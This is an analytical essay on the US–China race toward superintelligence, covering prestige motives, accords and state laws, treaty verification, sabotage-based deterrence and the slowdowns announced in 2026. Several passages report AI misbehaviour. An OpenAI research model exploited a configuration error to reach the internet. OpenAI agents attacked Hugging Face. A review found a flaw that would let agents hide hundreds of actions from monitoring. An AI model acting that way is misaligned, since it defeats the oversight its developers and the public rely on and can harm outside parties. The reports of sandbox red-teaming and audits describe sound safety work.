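Governments also race for prestige. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". One of his defence officials thought it had helped by setting a precedent for American spy satellites to fly over other countries. The rocket mattered more because it could carry a warhead. But the public felt humiliated, and within a year Congress had created NASA and increased spending on science education. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025, although a rival's good model is not by itself a military threat.

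The missile gap shows that a race can continue after the claim behind it has proved false. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence, using new satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration kept building anyway. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) describes a meeting in which Kennedy's advisers argued that 450 new missiles would be as useful as the 950 that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had requested. McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". The final force had 1,000. Strategy explains some of this, since extra missiles could be aimed at Soviet ones, but the reason McNamara gave was what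 Congress would accept.

The United States spent the first three years of the Moon race competing with a rival that had not properly started. Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, but the Soviet leadership approved its own crewed landing programme only in August 1964. Kennedy privately told the head of NASA in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space". Once the public goal had become a contest, it was hard to share. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition in September 1963, but Congress then barred NASA from paying for one with a communist country without congressional consent.

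Apollo also shows how a prestige race can end. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and by late 1970 the agency had cancelled the last three planned landings. Putting an astronaut on the Moon was a clear endpoint, but AGI may not have one, so a government racing for prestige might never reach a point where it could stop, or might declare victory after an impressive demonstration.

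The Trump administration's language suggests that prestige also matters in 2026. On October 4 the president created a Super Intelligence Force to make sure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### What would change if the rival stopped?

One way to separate these motives is to ask what each racer would do if its rival verifiably stopped.

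| Motive | If China stopped | If American competitors stopped but China continued |
|---|---|---|
| A government's security | Slow down and use the lead for safety | Keep going |
| A company's profit | Keep going, because American competitors would | Slow down while Chinese models stayed behind |
| A government's prestige | Keep going until a visible win | Keep going until a visible win |

Nobody can test directly whether companies would race without a national rival, but their current behaviour gives some clues. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, American companies are already moving quickly without a national rival in that race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that "the race to AGI that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". The companies could reply that China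 would speed up if they slowed down, and the present evidence can't rule that out.

Companies' responses to regulation are another clue to their motives. A company that refuses to pause alone may fear either American or Chinese competitors. A rule that slowed every American developer equally would remove most of the fear of American competitors, so a company that still objected would have to cite China, the cost, or flaws in the rule. Trump's agreement to allow sales of advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue looks more commercial than strategic.

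### Which restraints bind

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those dates will at least let outsiders check which companies have kept their promises.

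State laws do bind developers. California's is already in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its requirements for a safety framework and yearly independent audits start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will require regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models companies use internally, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Developers must send the incident reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

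These laws mainly require companies to write down, publish and report what they do. They don't limit how fast anyone trains a model. Each developer also writes its own safety framework, so it can choose promises that are easy to keep. The fines are small too. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

Washington might also override the state laws. So far it has tried an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading House bill would have barred states from adding new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors said in November that she was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

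Liability could change companies' incentives more directly, because it makes them pay for harm to others. In the example at the start of this section, a company acted as if C were 1 when the true figure was 10. If courts made it bear a fifth of the harm, its C would be 2, and it would pause if its competitor did. It would pause alone only if courts made it bear almost nine tenths. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability works poorly against the largest disasters.

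Courts have not yet settled how far AI developers are liable for harm. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Companies can therefore benefit commercially from warnings about AI's dangers as well as from warnings about China.

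Securities law already binds Anthropic as a listed company. Almost a third of its filing describes risks, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. But disclosure rules protect investors against hidden dangers, and a company that fully discloses a risk of catastrophe can keep taking it.

Customers have no legal power over a developer's pace, but they can refuse to buy. A hospital or bank that gives an AI agent access to its records wants one that follows instructions, so developers have a commercial reason to do some kinds of safety work. Customers have the least influence over models that a company hasn't released. For example, OpenAI's agents weren't doing work for a customer when they attacked Hugging Face.

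## Compare racing with limits and slower development

A government that decides not to race could slow its own developers while they are ahead, slow them only as long as its rival does the same, or negotiate limits that bind both sides. In the table, "deterrence fails" means the winner can disarm the loser.

| Choice | Gain if deterrence survives | Loss if deterrence survives | Gain if deterrence fails | Loss if deterrence fails |
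|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Better odds of a modest prize | More risk of disaster, and a rival more likely to race | Better odds of being the side that can disarm the other | More risk from AI that is harder to control, and perhaps a preventive attack |
| Slow down alone while ahead | Time for safety work | Part of the lead, with some trade and influence | Time for safety work and for hardening nuclear forces | The rival may overtake and disarm the leader |
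| Slow down if the rival does | Time for safety work on both sides | A short head start for a rival that resumes first, and later benefits from AI | Both sides can harden their forces | The head start might be enough |
| Negotiate limits | The most time, and less reason to fear cheating | Later benefits, and intrusive inspections | A ban on the most dangerous work | One hidden project could decide everything |

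### Slowing down alone or together

A leader that slows down alone gives up part of its lead for a lower risk of disaster. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of winning, a 15 percent risk of disaster and a C of 1, and each month of pausing lowers its chance of winning by three percentage points. A month's pause is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of disaster by at least about 0.4 percentage points when W is 0.3, or about 1.6 points when W is 1. The leader can also speed up again before its rival overtakes it, provided it knows how long its lead is.

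A country can slow down on condition that its rival does the same, without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing on this basis in November 1958, without inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and carried out more than 50 tests in the next few months, including the largest explosion ever. The United States resumed testing within two weeks. The Soviet head start did little lasting harm to American security, because the American arsenal could still retaliate. The three countries signed a partial test ban in 1963.

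Other countries could detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a government might not learn for months that its rival had resumed training a powerful AI model. Even an informal slowdown would therefore need some monitoring.

### What limits could cover

A cap on computing power limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. A ban on certain kinds of training could cover, for example, AI that builds its successor without human involvement. A moratorium stops all work on superintelligence until researchers can show it is safe.

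The Future of Life Institute published the best-known moratorium proposal, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree. The institute's March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused.

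Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, went further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by China and the United States that would limit the scale of AI training and ban some research. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that new ways of building AI could make the limits less effective.

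Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work. Its supporters expect governments to stop when tests reveal a dangerous ability such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. They argue that a treaty without a way to check compliance would be ineffective because each side would fear the other's secret work and keep developing AI.

### How inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start with factory records, follow shipments and confirm that each chip is where its owner claims. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a location-reporting feature to chips, and note that governments would also have to confirm that owners had really scrapped old ones. Renting complicates the count because the company that trains a model may not own the servers.

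Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as network taps, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several of these at once, but Baker and colleagues warn that major technical problems remain, so governments could not use the whole system yet.

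An inspector who sees enough to be sure that a data centre is following the rules may also see trade secrets or military work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector instead, to read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. They call this speculative. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

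A cap on computing power is easier to check than a limit on what a model can do, but computing power is a worse measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a fixed cap would allow stronger models every year. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, which a qualified agency would set, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

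OpenAI wants to base its thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with internal code.

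Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with nearly as much access as an employee, as bank supervisors do. A pilot review at OpenAI shows why this could help. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. China is unlikely to give American evaluators such access, or to trust their findings about OpenAI, so checks between the two countries would probably start with chips and data centres.

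### How much would cheating matter?

Inspectors do not have to find every chip, because a small secret project would take months to catch up. Suppose an agreement freezes AI at its present level, and one country secretly continues with a sixteenth of the chips it would otherwise have used. By the earlier rule of thumb, the project would need about 13 months to reach the frozen level. With a quarter of the chips, it would need six or seven months. Inspectors would have less time if the project started from an existing model instead of training a new one.

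The effect of undetected cheating on the honest side depends on the prize. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two equal rivals each face a 15 percent risk of disaster if both race, and C is 1. If both keep to the limits, the risk falls to 5 percent. If only the rival cheats, it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and its AI has a 15 percent risk of causing a disaster.

| Honest state's expected payoff | Deterrence fails (W = 1) | Deterrence survives (W = 0.3) |
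|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.275 | 0.573 |
| Both keep to the limits | 0.425 | 0.758 |
| Only the rival cheats | 0.060 | 0.536 |
| Chance of cheating at which racing becomes better | 41% | 84% |

If the winner could disarm the loser, a state should refuse the agreement once it thinks cheating is more than 41 percent likely. If deterrence survives, a state can sign even with a rival that will probably cheat. The rival also has less reason to cheat. Cheating raises the cheater's payoff from 0.425 to 0.550 when W is 1, but lowers it from 0.758 to 0.683 when W is 0.3, because a better chance of winning a small prize doesn't make up for the extra danger.

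The Soviet Union cheated on a far larger scale than this after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. It expanded a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, and Moscow admitted to it only in 1992. The hidden weapons gave the Soviet Union no power to dictate terms, because American nuclear forces could retaliate throughout.

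The same case also shows a weakness in the argument. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A hidden AI project would have no outside evaluators and could not ask for help. If secrecy doubled the cheater's risk of disaster to 30 percent, the highest chance of cheating that a state should accept would fall from 84 to 43 percent.

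A rival might also cheat because its leaders underestimate the danger of secret work. If they believed it was as safe as work within the limits, they would expect cheating to raise their payoff from 0.758 to 0.843, even with deterrence intact. So both inspection and agreement about the risks matter.

The argument also depends on cheating not breaking deterrence, but a government with a secret AI project might use it to look for submarines. Averaging the two worlds with q at 0.2 lowers the acceptable chance of cheating from 84 to 71 percent, which is still high. But the honest side might not know that it needed better decoys or quieter submarines, so q could be higher when one side cheats than when both race openly. Taiwan and other places without nuclear weapons would have even less protection. Imperfect checks are safest when each government keeps hardening its nuclear forces and the treaty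 lets it leave quickly.

### Sabotage as enforcement

Hendrycks and colleagues would enforce restraint with threats instead of relying on a treaty alone. They expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage by its rivals, and call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the AI powers, because data centres are easy to attack.

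They describe the attacks as a ladder, starting with spying on developers' messages. A rival could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training results are hard to predict, so the developer might never know that anyone had interfered. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile strikes on the same targets, and threats against things unrelated to AI.

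The strategy also involves cooperation. Governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to put those data centres underground, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the builder would remain vulnerable to sabotage during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to make inspections attractive, since a company that runs ordinary AI services would want its rival to know that. They imagine that the two sides would eventually have a joint off-switch.

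Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives a rough probability for each:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent).
- It then delays American development by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying them gives an overall chance of about 25 percent. The first step depends heavily on the nuclear premise, and Delaney lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that step. If a secure arsenal lowered China's expectation from 70 to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 11 percent.

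If nuclear deterrence survives, the upper part of the ladder also becomes less believable, for the same reason that preventive war becomes less likely. The threat of sabotage is therefore most convincing when racing also looks most attractive. The exception is loss of control, because a government that thought an American project might release an uncontrollable AI would have a reason to damage it no matter how safe its own arsenal was.

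It is also unclear when a rival should attack. Delaney points out that the United States could expand its data centres and training runs so gradually that no single step would justify a response. He also gives the opposing view that vague threats can deter. NATO has never announced exactly which Russian aircraft it would shoot down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. A rival could also show its limits by starting with small attacks that leave time to negotiate, then escalating.

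### Mazarr's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr rejects the threat of sabotage and fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or that it would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.

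He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could attack first without facing retaliation, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to attack first.

His own strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI progress and accidents. It would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most important, it would make its society and its AI industry hard to cripple, with dispersed data centres, much better cybersecurity and practice at running essential services during a breakdown.

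This approach depends on a forecast that AI will advance through many small steps and reach different fields at different times. Scientific discoveries need testing and goods need factories, so no country would suddenly be able to overpower its rivals. If the forecast is right, the remaining dangers are mostly misuse and accidents, and threatening China's data centres does little to prevent either. An intelligence explosion would undermine the approach, though, because a promise not to attack would mean little to a government that expects its rival to disarm it next month.

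His strategy resembles RAND's rideout strategy, but adds a promise of restraint. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and Beijing could see "never falling decisively behind" as racing. It would work well alongside negotiated limits, because a resilient country has less to fear from a rival that cheats. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) likewise treat stability among competing powers as necessary for people to benefit from AI, whatever else people want from it.

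### What slowing down looked like in 2026

The first large call to slow down this year came in July, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Kaplan had used a similar argument to defend dropping Anthropic's promise to pause.

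Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI so that safety work could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. That reaction isn't surprising, since Amodei's plan would limit China's access to chips while asking for its help.

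OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that month after an accident in which one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed without internet access on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

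The pause was useful but very short. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on the partisan blog Freedom Bunker.

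Anthropic's slowdown is longer and didn't follow an accident. On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will follow.

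Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, the delay uses up about 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China if Chinese companies keep their pace. They may slow down too, since they learn so much from American models.

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it also now waits 14 days before using that model for research on future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend it. If a company trained a much better model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of that research for 12 percent of the cycle, while a 90-day wait would keep it out for 75 percent. The longer wait would slow the feedback from AI to AI research, and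 that feedback is the most likely way for a short lead to become a decisive one.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and raise that limit as safety improves. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future. Diario TI notes that they give governments no specific role and do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law that lets regulators block training.

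### The case against slowing

Slowing down delays AI's benefits, and some people will die waiting for them. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that getting such benefits sooner is better, all else being equal.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths (an invented figure), a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. A one-point rise in the chance of human extinction would kill about 80 million of the people alive today, on average. The delay therefore saves lives if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 of a percentage point. That is about a fifth of the total risk if the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimate,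 and less than a fiftieth if it is 5 percent.

None of these numbers includes W, so this is an argument for speed even without a rival. It is stronger for medicine than for ordinary business. *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), an opinion article in The National, reports that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI somewhere last year, but fewer than 10 percent used AI agents in almost any given business function. Companies could gain for years from models that already exist.

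Shortly after the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A long moratorium by the United States alone might well do that. The objection is much weaker against a pause of a few months by a leader that can resume at any time, and it doesn't apply to limits that China also keeps. If China did overtake, the harm would be smaller as long as the United States could still retaliate. Amodei shares the fear that authoritarian countries will get there first, so he rejects a complete halt and wants slower development alongside tighter chip controls.

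Another objection is that those who slow down lose influence over safety. Anthropic's strategy depends on this idea. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but replies that a company in second place can also set this kind of example, and that Anthropic's speed pushes others to race towards superintelligence. A company far behind would attract fewer of the best researchers, but a few months' delay is unlikely to put Anthropic that far behind.

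Slowing development by law creates a different risk, that the government will use the law badly. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would control the officials. Le Pogam also expects the large companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei would address the concern about competition by exempting smaller companies. The concern about officials' power is harder to answer, because a president who could stop any laboratory's training could also favour a laboratory that helped him.
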